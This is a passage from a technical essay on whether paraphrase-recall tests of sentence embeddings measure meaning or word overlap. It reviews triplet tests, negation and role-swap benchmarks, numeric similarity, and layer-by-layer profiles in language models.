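Paraphrase recall depends on the distractors as well as the paraphrase, so the queries should be split by more than the paraphrase's word overlap with the query. A better measure is that overlap minus the highest overlap of any distractor. When the difference is negative, ranking by overlap always puts a distractor first. A model's recall at 1 on those queries therefore measures how often it ranks the paraphrase first when that form of word matching cannot.

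Another control is to rewrite the paraphrases so that they share few words with their queries. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) made a similar change to a small search collection, replacing the items in its texts with synonyms. BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while a Qwen3 embedding model's fell by 38.9%. Exact word matching therefore can't explain all of the embedding model's success. The embedding model's drop may reflect some dependence on exact words, or synonyms that don't mean quite the same thing. Rewriting can't rule out synonym matching, because averaged word vectors may still match the replacements to the original words.

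A test can also equalise overlap, so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases share about the same number of words. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) did this with PAWS-X, a multilingual collection built partly by swapping words. A classifier using a model's hidden states after the model had read both sentences together recognised paraphrases better than classifiers using a separate vector for each sentence. The gap remained when the researchers substituted invented words, and when they trained the separate-vector classifiers on 49,000 pairs. This suggests that much of what a model can work out by comparing two sentences is missing from their separate vectors, or at least hard to extract. The evidence covers only PAWS-style sentences.

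### The triplet test

The most severe control uses distractors that share more words with the query than the paraphrase does, so that word matching gives the wrong answer. This is the aim of the triplet test that Rizwan and colleagues published in June 2026. Each triplet contains an anchor $a$ (the query), a paraphrase $p$ and a distractor $d$. With $D$ as the distance between two sentence embeddings, the triplet success rate over a set $\mathcal{T}$ of triplets is

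$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{(a,p,d)\in\mathcal{T}} \mathbf{1}\bigl[D(a,p) < \min\{D(a,d),\,D(p,d)\}\bigr]$$

The anchor and paraphrase must be closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The search therefore has to succeed whether the anchor or the paraphrase is the query. The researchers scale every embedding to length 1 before measuring distance, so cosine similarity would give the same results.

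The triplets come from two datasets. The researchers took 5,000 samples from the first, CounterFact. For each statement, they paired each of five paraphrases with each of the five statements about other subjects, out of ten available, that overlapped most with the original. This gives 25 triplets per sample and 125,000 in total. Triplets from the same sample are not independent because they reuse the same sentences.

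The second dataset, SugarCrepe++, supplied 4,752 triplets of photo captions. Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, 2024) built it from pairs of captions, one correct and one incorrect but similarly worded. They prompted the language model Mistral 7B to write a second correct caption in different words, then used another prompt to have it check that caption. Two human experts corrected the remaining errors.

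The table shows one triplet from each dataset. The overlap scores use the same rules as before, with "inside" and "outside" counted as ordinary words.

| | CounterFact | SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Justin Fleming was originally from | A motorcycle is parked inside of a building. |
| Paraphrase | Justin Fleming was native to | The building contains the parked motorcycle. |
| Distractor | Andrew Durante is originally from | A motorcycle is parked outside of a building. |
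| Jaccard, anchor and paraphrase | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Jaccard, anchor and distractor | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Weighted overlap, anchor and paraphrase | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Weighted overlap, anchor and distractor | 0.09 | 0.60 |

In the CounterFact example, word matching picks the right answer, even though the dataset is supposed to make word matching fail. In the motorcycle example, plain overlap picks the distractor. The weighted score can't separate the paraphrase from the distractor, because the two also have an overlap of 0.60 with each other.

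That three-way tie illustrates the chance level. If the three distances in a triplet are interchangeable, each is equally likely to be the smallest, so the success rate is one third. It would be one half if the paraphrase only had to be closer to the anchor than the distractor is. A model can also score well below one third. Ranking by plain word overlap fails every triplet like the one about the motorcycle, so a success rate near zero suggests that the distances depend on wording.

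Rizwan and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each in a version trained only to predict text and a version further trained to follow instructions. They also tested the embedding models Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. The ordinary language models made overlap errors throughout their layers, though fewer in the later ones. Instruction training raised the success rate in the later layers, but the models still had many failures on SugarCrepe++.

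The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact but failed on SugarCrepe++, especially when the distractor changed only an attribute or a relation. The researchers attribute the CounterFact result partly to the dataset, which mainly changes names and leaves the rest of the statement unchanged.

Dumpala and colleagues had already tested nine older embedding models on SugarCrepe++, using a success rule equivalent to the triplet rule. The models succeeded on 57% to 69% of triplets when the five kinds of edit were weighted equally. Their four human testers, who had to pick out the incorrect caption, averaged 96.4%. Weighting the kinds of edit equally gives a lot of weight to two small groups of difficult triplets. Counting every triplet equally raises the models' range to about 71% to 79%.

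These figures are well above one third, even though the incorrect captions were written to resemble one of the correct ones, so exact word matching is a poor explanation for the models' successes. Synonym matching could explain some of them, and testing averaged word vectors on the same triplets would show how many. The gap between the models and humans shows that a large share of the errors comes from the models rather than from ambiguous captions.

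Comparing texts token by token doesn't remove the influence of shared words either. For each of 500 news articles, Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write a distractor that reused the article's words but was about something else. BERTScore, which matches the hidden states of individual tokens, gave the distractor a score at least as high as the real summary's for 64% of the articles.

### When the paraphrase is closer despite sharing fewer words

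Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, reached a more favourable conclusion about ordinary language models. Their method stores corrections to a model's knowledge separately and uses hidden states to decide which correction applies to a new question. The method works only if a reworded question lies closer to the original than other questions do.

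To test whether shared words explain the result, Liu and colleagues paired each question in a dataset called UnKE with the other question whose wording overlapped with it most, as measured by ROUGE-L. These distractors averaged 0.61, compared with 0.51 for the paraphrases. Even so, the paraphrases' last-token hidden states were clearly closer overall to those of the original questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the distances reflect meaning more than matching words.

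Their example shows another possible explanation.

| Question | ROUGE-L | Similarity of hidden states | Weighted overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, asking for Bae Geu-rin's notable achievements and contributions in the fashion industry | – | – | – |
| What notable accomplishments and impacts has Bae Geu-rin made in the fashion world? | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| What are William Watson's notable achievements and contributions in the field of medicine? | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.18 |

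The first two score columns come from Liu and colleagues. The last column uses the invented weights from the Cologne example and scores the paraphrase higher. ROUGE-L gives "and" as much weight as a name, so it scores the question about William Watson as closer than a rarity-weighted word matcher would. The distractor also replaces fashion with medicine, which gives the model a second easy clue.

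CounterFact provides a rough test of whether a changed name is enough to separate distractors from paraphrases. In the earlier version that Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues used, the average Jaccard similarity to the original statement was 0.430 for distractors and 0.401 for paraphrases, so overall word overlap did little to distinguish them. But only the paraphrases kept the name. At the second layer, the distractor was closer to the original than the paraphrase was in only 10% of cases for GPT2-XL and 11% for Llama-2-7b.

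Such early success fits the name explanation, because two layers leave little room to represent the whole sentence. The share of errors also rose in the middle layers, which would be odd if the early success came from sentence meaning. But Rizwan and colleagues found that in T5-small at the same layer, the distractor was closer in 46% of cases, so keeping the name doesn't guarantee success in every model.

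The embedding models do worse on SugarCrepe++, whose captions generally describe unnamed people and objects. This is consistent with shared names making paraphrases easier to match, but SugarCrepe++ also uses different kinds of sentences and edits, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of names.

Changed names could therefore plausibly explain much of Liu and colleagues' result, but the evidence doesn't establish this. A better test would keep the name and change the question, for example by asking about Bae Geu-rin's failures in the fashion industry. Another would replace every name with the same placeholder. If the paraphrases stayed closer than the distractors in both tests, name matching would no longer explain the result. Reporting the share of questions for which the distractor was closer would also help, because two distributions can have clearly different averages and still overlap.

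### Using a word matcher to diagnose a benchmark

In *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), Rashid and Kellis studied searches where the right answer shares the query's underlying structure but not its wording. In one experiment, the queries were household tasks and the candidates were 336 records of a software agent carrying out such tasks in a simulator. A result counted as correct if it followed the same procedure as the query, such as heating an object, then putting it somewhere. Stricter rules also required a different object, or both a different object and a different receptacle. The table gives the share of 118 queries for which the top result was correct.

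| Rule for a correct result | Random ranking | Qwen3 embedding | Gemini embedding | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same procedure, any object | 16.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 50.0% |
| Different object | 15.3% | 17.8% | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| Different object and receptacle | 14.1% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

All three models scored below chance under the strictest rule. Rashid and Kellis take this as evidence that the models rely more on literal words than on structure. But with 118 queries, only MiniLM's shortfall clearly exceeds sampling error.

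In the first row, for about 64% of queries, the Qwen3 model's top result followed the right procedure but repeated the object or receptacle. Such records make up only about 3% of the pool, so the model ranked them first far more often than chance would. But a model that ranked records by both procedure and matching objects would also score below chance under the strictest rule. The result therefore shows that shared words affect the ranking, but not that the model ignores procedures.

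A second experiment used two embedding models to search 117,088 mathematics problems for the originals of 500 reworded ones. The pool also contained near misses that kept an original's wording but changed the mathematics. When the rewording was heavy, neither model ranked the original first for any query. The original was in the top ten for 55.4% of these queries with the Gemini model and 21.0% with Qwen3. Across light and heavy rewording, at least 95% of the incorrect top results were more similar to the query on the surface than the original was.

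Rashid and Kellis then used a simple word matcher to check whether wording helps or misleads in each benchmark. It takes an embedding model's top ten candidates and sorts them again by the average of three scores: Jaccard similarity, similarity in spelling and similarity in length. They measure its effect as

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{new recall at 1} - \text{old recall at 1}}{\text{recall at 10} - \text{old recall at 1}}$$

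The denominator is the largest improvement that reordering the top ten could achieve. A positive value means the surface scores improve the ranking, and a negative value means they make it worse.

On the lightly reworded mathematics problems, the result was −4.8% for Qwen3 and −9.1% for the Gemini model, which means Gemini's recall at 1 fell from 12.2% to about 4.4%. Recall at 1 didn't change on the heavily reworded problems, but it was already zero and couldn't fall. In the household searches that required a different object, the word matcher closed 26% to 36% of the gap.

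Rashid and Kellis attribute the opposite signs to how the benchmarks were made. In the mathematics benchmark, the wrong answers share more of the query's wording than the right ones by design. In the household tasks, verbs such as "heat" help identify the procedure. On a subset of 40 queries, matching only the verbs produced most of the improvement, while matching only the nouns produced little. Some of the benefit may also come from a difference in the text compared, because the word matcher used only each record's task description, while the embedding models also used the full sequence of actions.

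The same check works for paraphrase recall. If sorting the top ten by word overlap raises recall at 1, the paraphrases tend to share more words with the query than the distractors do, and word matching may explain part of a high score. If it lowers recall at 1, the distractors tend to share more words, and the model's successes are better evidence of meaning. A change near zero is harder to interpret because the embedding model may already use overlap as much as the word matcher does. Ranking the whole pool by overlap avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on which ten candidates the model selected.

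## Negation, roles and quantities: which differences of meaning the test detects

A search for "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" among a thousand unrelated news sentences should easily find "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", because no other candidate is likely to mention both polar bears and obesity. Recall would still be high if the vector reflected only those two topics and left out whether the DNA helps or harms, whether the sentence affirms or denies this, and how large the effect is.

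Suppose a model's vectors record topics and participants perfectly and nothing else. Recall at 1 is then 100% if the pool has one sentence per topic. If the researcher adds a negated copy of every query, each copy ties with the paraphrase, and recall falls to 50% with random tie-breaking. Vectors that also reflect wording can do worse, because the copy repeats the query's words. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the polar bear sentences in nine embedding models. In eight of them, the negated copy was closer to the query than the paraphrase was (cosines of 0.94 and 0.82 in one model). In the ninth, both cosines were 0.95.

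A recall test detects only the kinds of difference that its distractors contain, so each kind needs distractors of its own.

### Negation and opposites

Negating a word and replacing it with its opposite roughly cancel out, so "I am not guilty" means about the same as "I am innocent". Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022), in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*, built the SemAntoNeg test on this pattern. Each of its 3,152 entries has a query and three candidates, only one of which paraphrases it. The guilty–innocent pair comes from the paper, and the two wrong candidates below are invented to match it.

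| Candidate for "I am not guilty" | Meaning | Jaccard similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| I am innocent | Same | 0.40 |
| I am not innocent | Opposite | 0.60 |
| I am guilty | Opposite | 0.75 |

Ranking by shared words puts the right answer last. Vahtola and colleagues tested about a hundred models, and the best were trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Most models designed for paraphrasing were mediocre.

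In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023), Chiang and colleagues also found that training data was the main influence on how encoders behaved. HEROS pairs each sentence with altered copies that contain a synonym, an antonym, a typo, a random word or a negation. They tested more than 60 encoders, and most of the unsupervised ones were insensitive to negation. Encoders with similar scores on human similarity ratings could also behave very differently on HEROS, so a good score on those ratings is weak evidence of how an encoder handles negation.

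Newer models do better on SemAntoNeg, but their scores vary widely. Cao found that two older models averaged 33.3%, the score expected from guessing, and eight newer ones averaged 58.6%. One embedding model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model reached 81.8%, while two others built on language models scored 55.0% and 58.5%.

Cao's main test is simpler and amounts to recall at 1 with two candidates. It uses sentence pairs that people had rated at least 4 out of 5 for similarity. A program negates the first sentence, and the model has to place the original closer to the second sentence than to the negated copy. The eight newer models averaged 77.25%, against 50% for guessing. Some of the failures may be due to the labels, since the PARAPHRASUS researchers accepted only 32% of their sample of pairs in this range as paraphrases.

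In these models, negating a sentence moves its vector roughly as far as rewording it and losing an important detail. The same data include pairs rated between 3 and 4, which the rating guidelines describe as roughly equivalent but with some important information different or missing. In these pairs, the original sentence was closer to its negated copy than to its partner 51.6% of the time.

Both of these tests mix meaning with wording, because negating a sentence usually changes a word or two while paraphrasing it changes many. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the two by comparing reversals and paraphrases that shared about the same proportion of words with the original. Each encoder setup was scored on the chance that a paraphrase pair has a higher cosine similarity than a reversal pair, where guessing would score 0.5. The two strongest of nine setups scored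 between 0.79 and 0.90. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten pairs of each kind per task, but they suggest that good encoders detect reversals and that heavy rewording in a paraphrase often lowers the cosine more than a reversal does.

Even when a paraphrase and a negation change a similar amount of text, the negation can get the higher similarity score. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about funding gave a cosine of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98.

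### What reweighting repaired

If negation is in the vector but counts for little, giving some entries more weight should help. Cao tested this without retraining the models. For a query $T$, its paraphrase $P$ and its negated copy $N$, the contribution of entry $k$ to ranking the paraphrase first is

$$v_k = \frac{T_k P_k}{\|T\|\,\|P\|} - \frac{T_k N_k}{\|T\|\,\|N\|}$$

These contributions add up to $\cos(T,P) - \cos(T,N)$, so a positive total means a correct choice. Cao averaged each $v_k$ over the training examples and divided by the largest average to get $\bar v_k$. Entry $k$ of every embedding was then multiplied by

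$$w_k = \frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar v_i}}$$

where $a$ sets the strength of the correction. At $a = 0$ all the weights are equal and the cosines stay as they were.

| Test | Examples used to set the weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase or negated copy, eight models | Rated pairs with negated copies | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| SemAntoNeg, same eight models | Rated pairs with negated copies | 58.6% | 61.0% |
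| SemAntoNeg, same eight models | 200 from SemAntoNeg | 59.2% | 73.7% |
| SemAntoNeg, same eight models | 1,000 from SemAntoNeg | 59.2% | 75.2% |
| SemAntoNeg, three models built on language models | 200 from SemAntoNeg | 65.1% | 77.0% |

Multiplying each entry by a fixed number can't add information about a sentence, so the improvement must come from distinctions that were already in the vectors but had too little weight in the cosine. In an invented example of how this can happen, the three entries stand for topic, wording and whether the sentence is negated.

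| Sentence | Vector | Cosine with query | Cosine after doubling the last entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (4, 2, 1) | | |
| Paraphrase | (4, 0, 1) | 0.900 | 0.913 |
| Negated copy | (4, 2, −1) | 0.905 | 0.667 |

Before the change, the negated copy ranks first even though its last entry has the opposite sign. Halving the wording entry instead would also put the paraphrase first, with a score of 0.972 against 0.889 for the negated copy. Cao's weights may work partly by reducing entries that reflect wording, so the gains don't show that the method found a set of "negation entries".

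The poor transfer in the second row is a reason to doubt that it did. Weights learned from simple negation added only 2.4 points on SemAntoNeg. Weights learned from 200 SemAntoNeg examples added about 14.5, but still left about a quarter of the answers wrong. The vectors may lack those distinctions, or may contain them in a form that weighting single entries can't bring out.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) provides more direct evidence that negation is present. It examined the text encoders of models that match images with text. Subtracting the vector for a concept from the vector for its negation left a difference about 31% as long as an embedding. These differences pointed in broadly the same direction for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. The paper concludes that the encoder represents negation and that the failure occurs when the model compares vectors. However, the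 phrases were as simple as "not a X", and full sentences may be harder.

### Swapped roles and word order

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" have the same words but describe opposite journeys. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) presents 108,463 sentence pairs built around such cases. The researchers' program labelled each word in a sentence by its type, such as adjective or place name, then refilled each position with a word of the same type from the same sentence. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" The researchers used a language model to filter out results that sounded unnatural. Since most swaps change the meaning, they also added paraphrases made by translating sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least four agreed.

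After training on Quora question pairs, BERT labelled over 90% of Quora's own pairs correctly but only 33% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so answering "paraphrase" every time would have done almost as well. The Quora data encourage that habit because only about 1,000 of the 400,000 pairs have identical words in both sentences, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Adding some 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on the PAWS pairs to 85%, while a model that ignored word order failed to learn from them.

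BERT processed both sentences together, so its 85% score doesn't show that vectors computed separately for each sentence can record who did what. The embedding models that Peng and colleagues tested on PAWS sentences ranked the paraphrase above word-swapped copies far less than 85% of the time.

There is also a theoretical argument that single vectors are bad at this. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, adapt it from work on image–text models. If a text's vector has to stay close to the vectors of the things it mentions, the best choice is roughly their sum, scaled to length 1:

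$$e(x_1 x_2) \approx \frac{e(x_1) + e(x_2)}{\|e(x_1) + e(x_2)\|}$$

Like an average of word vectors, a sum ignores order, so it can't separate "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". An embedding that is roughly a sum therefore can't keep all such pairs apart from paraphrases by a fixed margin, though we can't tell from this how many pairs fail. Because the sum is only approximate, real models may also depart from it, and experiments are needed to measure how far.

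### The same edits with an English or a foreign query

*Sentence Smith*, by Li and colleagues, which is the source of the snake and tiger example, makes it possible to compare different kinds of edit. A program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one part of the graph, and writes a new sentence from the result. Li and colleagues used this program to make distractors for 13,193 paraphrase pairs. They kept an edited sentence only if an inference model classified it as contradicting the original with more than 90% confidence. Two people checked 200 of the results and found that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them.

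*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) applied four of the five edits to English sentences and used a translation of the original as the query. The model has to place the translation closer to the original English sentence than to the edited one. Guessing gives 50% in both tests. The table's examples are variations on "The big snake bites the tiger". The second column averages scores over 29 models, and the last three average scores over about 200 languages.

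| Edit | Li and colleagues, English query | E5 (multilingual, large, instruct), foreign query | LaBSE, foreign query | Qwen3-Embedding-8B, foreign query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation ("does not bite") | 70.8% | 94.5% | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Opposite ("small snake") | 69.0% | 90.4% | 88.4% | 83.6% |
| Swapped roles ("tiger bites snake") | 79.2% | 88.2% | 90.3% | 82.1% |
| Broader term ("animal" for "snake") | 91.3% | 88.9% | 90.3% | 83.3% |
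| Missing detail (no tiger) | 89.7% | – | – | – |

Negation is among the hardest edits to detect when the query is in English, but the easiest for E5 and Qwen3 when the query is in another language. It was also the easiest on average in all three of ALEE's collections. One likely reason is that, as in xSIM++, a foreign query shares few words with any English candidate, so word overlap no longer favours the altered copy.

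The filters probably contribute too. Replacing "snake" with "animal" seldom contradicts the original sentence, so the few such edits that passed Li and colleagues' filter must have changed the meaning more than usual. That would make broader terms look easier than they are. In ALEE, which used a looser filter that rejected edits when one sentence clearly implied the other, broader terms were about as hard as swapped roles.

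A model's score can depend heavily on how the paraphrases are worded. Li and colleagues drew their pairs from two sources, with the same kinds of edit in both, and gave each model a combined score out of 1 on each. LaBSE, an encoder trained on translations, scored 0.97 with paraphrases from PAWS, which share nearly all their words with the query. This was the best score of the 29 models. With paraphrases written by ChatGPT, which share far fewer words with the query, LaBSE scored 0.54. Recall against near misses compares the effect of an edit with the effect of rewording, so a low score can mean that the model barely reacts to the edit or that it reacts strongly to new words.

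The 82% to 90% on swapped roles is much better than a plain sum of word vectors should manage, but it may overstate how well the models represent roles. A program generated the edited sentences, and some are strange. For example, one original sentence describes a team looking for an effect that tidal forces would cause. In the role-swapped version, the tide looks at effects and the team forces dark matter "to darken". A model could reject that sentence without encoding who did what. E5 and Qwen3 also received an instruction, which an ordinary recall test wouldn't include, to represent every detail so as to avoid matching hard negatives.

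Qwen3's scores rose with the number of parameters, but even its 8-billion-parameter version averaged below LaBSE, which has fewer than 600 million.

### Objects, attributes and relations

SugarCrepe++, the caption collection from the triplet test, divides its distractors into five groups. The examples are from Rizwan and colleagues.

| Edit | In the query | In the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | clocks on the wall | clocks on the ceiling |
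| Replace an attribute | open pizza boxes | closed pizza boxes |
| Replace a relation | parked inside a building | parked outside a building |
| Swap objects | holds a spoon, looks at a cupcake | looks at a spoon, holds a cupcake |
| Swap attributes | a hydrant with brown water | a brown hydrant with water |

Embedding models did best when the distractor changed the main object of the description. They had trouble with attributes and relations, as one would expect if their vectors mainly reflect topic and participants. Replacing a motorcycle with a bicycle changes what the caption is about, but moving the motorcycle outside the building keeps both objects the same. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that training by similarity rewards a model for using the easiest clue that separates its examples, often an object or a name.

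Swapped attributes are also difficult because the attribute word stays and only the thing it describes changes. In the hydrant captions, a vector has to record that "brown" describes the water. Ralev and colleagues trained encoders on distractors with negations, reversed spatial relations, and swapped roles or descriptions. The cosine between a sentence and its altered copy fell clearly for negation and spatial relations, but the improvement for swaps was less clear.

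### Numbers and units

Measurements are a useful test because we can calculate whether two of them mean the same thing. "2 kilometers" equals "2000 meters" and is a thousand times "2 meters", even though it looks more like "2 meters". The copies with changed numbers in xSIM++ test whether a model can detect the change, but not whether its embeddings place 98% closer to 97% than to 18%.

Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on phrases for lengths, weights, volumes and times. They counted how often the phrase for the closer quantity had the higher cosine. When compared with "2 meters", "2.5 meters" should score higher than "7 meters". The models averaged 68.1%, where guessing gives 50%, and the best reached 75.4%. The three Qwen3 models scored between 68.8% and 69.9%, and the largest scored lowest. In two models the researchers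 examined closely, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", presumably because both numbers end in .5.

Opitz and Michail tested whether spelling was responsible, using 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000. For every pair, they compared the cosine with the difference in value and with the number of edits needed to turn one string into the other. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 100 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

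| Model | Agreement with spelling | Agreement with size |
|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma (300M) | 51.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 47.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 36.7 | 18.3 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 27.7 | 26.1 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 21.0 | 28.1 |

In 19 of the 24 models, the similarity between numbers' embeddings was more strongly associated with their spelling, measured in characters or in tokens, than with their size. The margin was sometimes tiny, and mixing long decimals with short whole numbers could distort the comparison. But among whole numbers alone, similarity followed the characters more closely than the size in all 24 models, so the result doesn't depend on that mixture.

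Reweighting the embedding entries helped much less with quantities than with negation. Opitz and Michail trained a linear probe to predict how close two quantities were from the differences between their embeddings, so it could give more weight to useful entries. Average agreement with the true order rose only from 33.4 to 36.4, though one model gained 12.3 points and another lost 8.9. They conclude that the problem isn't just that the cosine underweights useful information. A more flexible probe might still find some, since this one could only apply a linear rule to the differences.

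All of this concerns bare phrases such as "5 meters". In a full sentence, the number is a small part of the text, and a paraphrase that converts kilometres to metres changes how that number is written. Adding a copy of the query with a slightly altered number to the pool would therefore make the test very hard, and few published recall scores come from such pools.

### When topic is all the user wants

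Whether ignoring a "not" is a fault arguably depends on what the embedding is used for. Someone searching for articles about polar bear DNA and obesity probably wants both the one that makes the claim and the one that denies it, so placing a negated sentence close to the original helps them. Cao makes a related point about human similarity ratings: the guidelines are mostly about shared topics and details and don't say how to treat a negation. Opitz and Michail note that similarity of spelling is often useful for product codes, dates and version numbers.

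Ralev and colleagues found that making a model more sensitive to differences of meaning can make it worse at search. They trained four encoders on ordinary search data, then trained fresh copies on a mixture that included near misses. On search benchmarks, the copies trained on the mixture scored 8% to 9% lower for three encoders and 40% lower for the fourth. Both versions trained for the same time, so the near misses may have displaced some ordinary examples, and the 40% drop looks peculiar to one encoder. Cao's reweighting did much less harm, lowering the average correlation with human ratings from 86.6 to 85.7, and a user can switch it off for topic searches.

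I find the reply convincing as a defence of the models, but it doesn't show that a high recall score is evidence of meaning. Anyone who says that a vector holds a sentence's meaning has chosen a purpose that requires the vector to distinguish "withhold the drug" from "administer the drug".

Ralev and colleagues recommend using sentence vectors to collect candidates on the right topic, then a second model to compare the query with each candidate token by token. A common method for this comparison, which matches each token to its most similar counterpart and adds up the scores, improved ordinary search but still scored near misses almost as high as identical sentences. A small network trained on the full grid of token similarities rejected the near misses much more reliably.

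## How the result changes from layer to layer

A language model has a separate set of hidden states at every layer, so a researcher can run the same test on each layer and plot the scores against depth. This curve is called a depth profile. Models have different numbers of layers, so papers usually give depth as a percentage, with layer 16 of 32 at 50%.

Researchers often use this layer-by-layer profile to infer where a model computes a sentence's meaning. In the first layers, the vectors still mostly reflect individual tokens, so two paraphrases have different vectors. If the paraphrases' vectors are close together a few layers later, the model has presumably combined the words into a representation that both sentences share. Near the output, the vectors must help predict the next token, so the paraphrases may move apart again.

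A drop in paraphrase recall from one layer to the next is hard to interpret. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so earlier information usually carries over. Paraphrases may move apart because the model has lost some of the meaning, or because a layer has added other information that now has more effect on the cosine similarity.

### Matching neighbourhoods in DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 layer by layer. Google's Gemini wrote 2,098 English statements of six to ten words, with instructions to avoid proper nouns. ChatGPT then loosely paraphrased each one using a different grammatical structure, and the researchers dropped pairs that shared too many words, leaving about 2,000. They also had language models translate the statements into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, and speakers of each language checked random samples. The translations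 serve as a second set of paraphrases.

Their published profile doesn't show recall. It shows whether two sets of vectors have matching neighbourhoods. Let $A$ be the vectors of the original statements at one layer and $B$ the vectors of their paraphrases. For each statement $i$, rank the other statements by their distance from it within $A$, and let $r^A_{ij}$ be the rank of statement $j$. Ranking the paraphrases within $B$ gives $r^B_{ij}$. With $N$ statements,

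$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_{i,j:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij} \;+ \sum_{i,j:\,r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\right)$$

The left-hand sum adds up the ranks in $B$ of each statement's nearest neighbour in $A$. The right-hand sum does the same with $A$ and $B$ swapped. If the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the similarity is about 0. If the nearest neighbours always correspond, the similarity is almost 1.

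Suppose there are 2,000 statements, and a statement's nearest neighbour in one set has an average rank of 200 in the other, in both directions. The similarity is then $1 - (200+200)/2000 = 0.8$. The similarity can therefore seem high even when the neighbourhoods match only roughly.

If a statement about a traveller at an inn lies nearest to one about a hiker at a lodge, the formula checks whether their paraphrases also lie near each other. It never compares a statement with its own paraphrase. Rotating all the paraphrase vectors by 90 degrees would leave the similarity unchanged, because the distances within each set would stay the same, but a search for the right paraphrase would mostly fail. Conversely, if the sentences are unrelated, every paraphrase might be easy to find while the similarity is low, because small accidents determine which other sentence is nearest.

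In DeepSeek-V3, the similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central layers and most of the later ones, and clearly fell only at the last layer. The curves for the six languages had a similar shape, with slightly higher values than those for the English paraphrases. Acevedo and colleagues also found the best match in a group of central layers in their earlier translation study.

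Randomly paired sentences had a similarity of about 0 at every layer, so the measure doesn't produce a peak in the middle layers on its own. Pairs that shared only their grammar scored high at every layer, so the rise toward the middle layers seems specific to shared meaning.

Part of the rise may come from the way the researchers built the vectors. They used only the last three tokens of each sentence, and in the earliest layers those tokens contain little information about the rest of the sentence. The match can improve only after the model has passed information from earlier tokens to later ones. A model that merely collected the sentence's words in its final tokens, without representing how they fit together, would show some of the same rise.

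### Removing what the translations share

To find out what the matching neighbourhoods depend on, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of each statement's six translations. Averaging should largely cancel details particular to one language and leave what the translations share. They then took the vectors of the statement and its paraphrase and removed the part of each that points along this average, just as Ren and colleagues removed the part that points along a model's mean. As a control, they repeated the removal with the translation average of an unrelated statement.

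Removing the matching average greatly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, mostly in the central layers. Removing the mismatched average reduced it less. The researchers also measured recall at 3, which gives the clearest figures. Each cell in the table shows the best layer's score.

| Removed from the vectors | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 91% | 55% |
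| Average of the sentence's own translations | 66% | 66% | 42% |
| Average of another sentence's translations | 83% | 88% | 53% |
| Average of sentences with the same grammar | 90% | 92% | 64% |

In DeepSeek-V3, the sentence's own translations lowered paraphrase recall by 19 points, while another sentence's translations lowered it by two. General damage to the vectors doesn't explain the difference, because a linear probe identified a sentence's grammatical pattern 85% of the time both before and after. Shared English words are also an unlikely explanation, since the average of the translations contains no English sentences.

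This is good evidence that a sentence and its paraphrase share a component with the sentence's translations. It is less clear what that component represents. Translations of "The snake bites the tiger" all concern snakes, tigers and biting, so their average could record the topic and the participants without recording who bites whom. The paraphrases of other statements in the pool were rarely similar enough in meaning to test whether it does.

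Removing one direction per sentence still leaves recall at 66%, far above the chance level of less than 0.2%. In the central layers, the translation average and a similar average for grammar together account for at most about 40% of a vector's squared length.

### A dip at mid-depth

Rizwan and colleagues found a different pattern with their triplet test, in which each distractor was supposed to share many words with the query. When they averaged all of a sentence's hidden states, the success rate often dipped at 40% to 60% of the model's depth, then recovered and levelled off in the later layers. When they used the last token's hidden state, the success rate usually flattened over the same range or rose slowly.

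One might expect the failures to peak where the vectors contain the most information about individual words. To check, the researchers trained a linear probe on each layer to recover a token from its own hidden state. The probe turns a hidden state $h$ into

$$z = Wh + b$$

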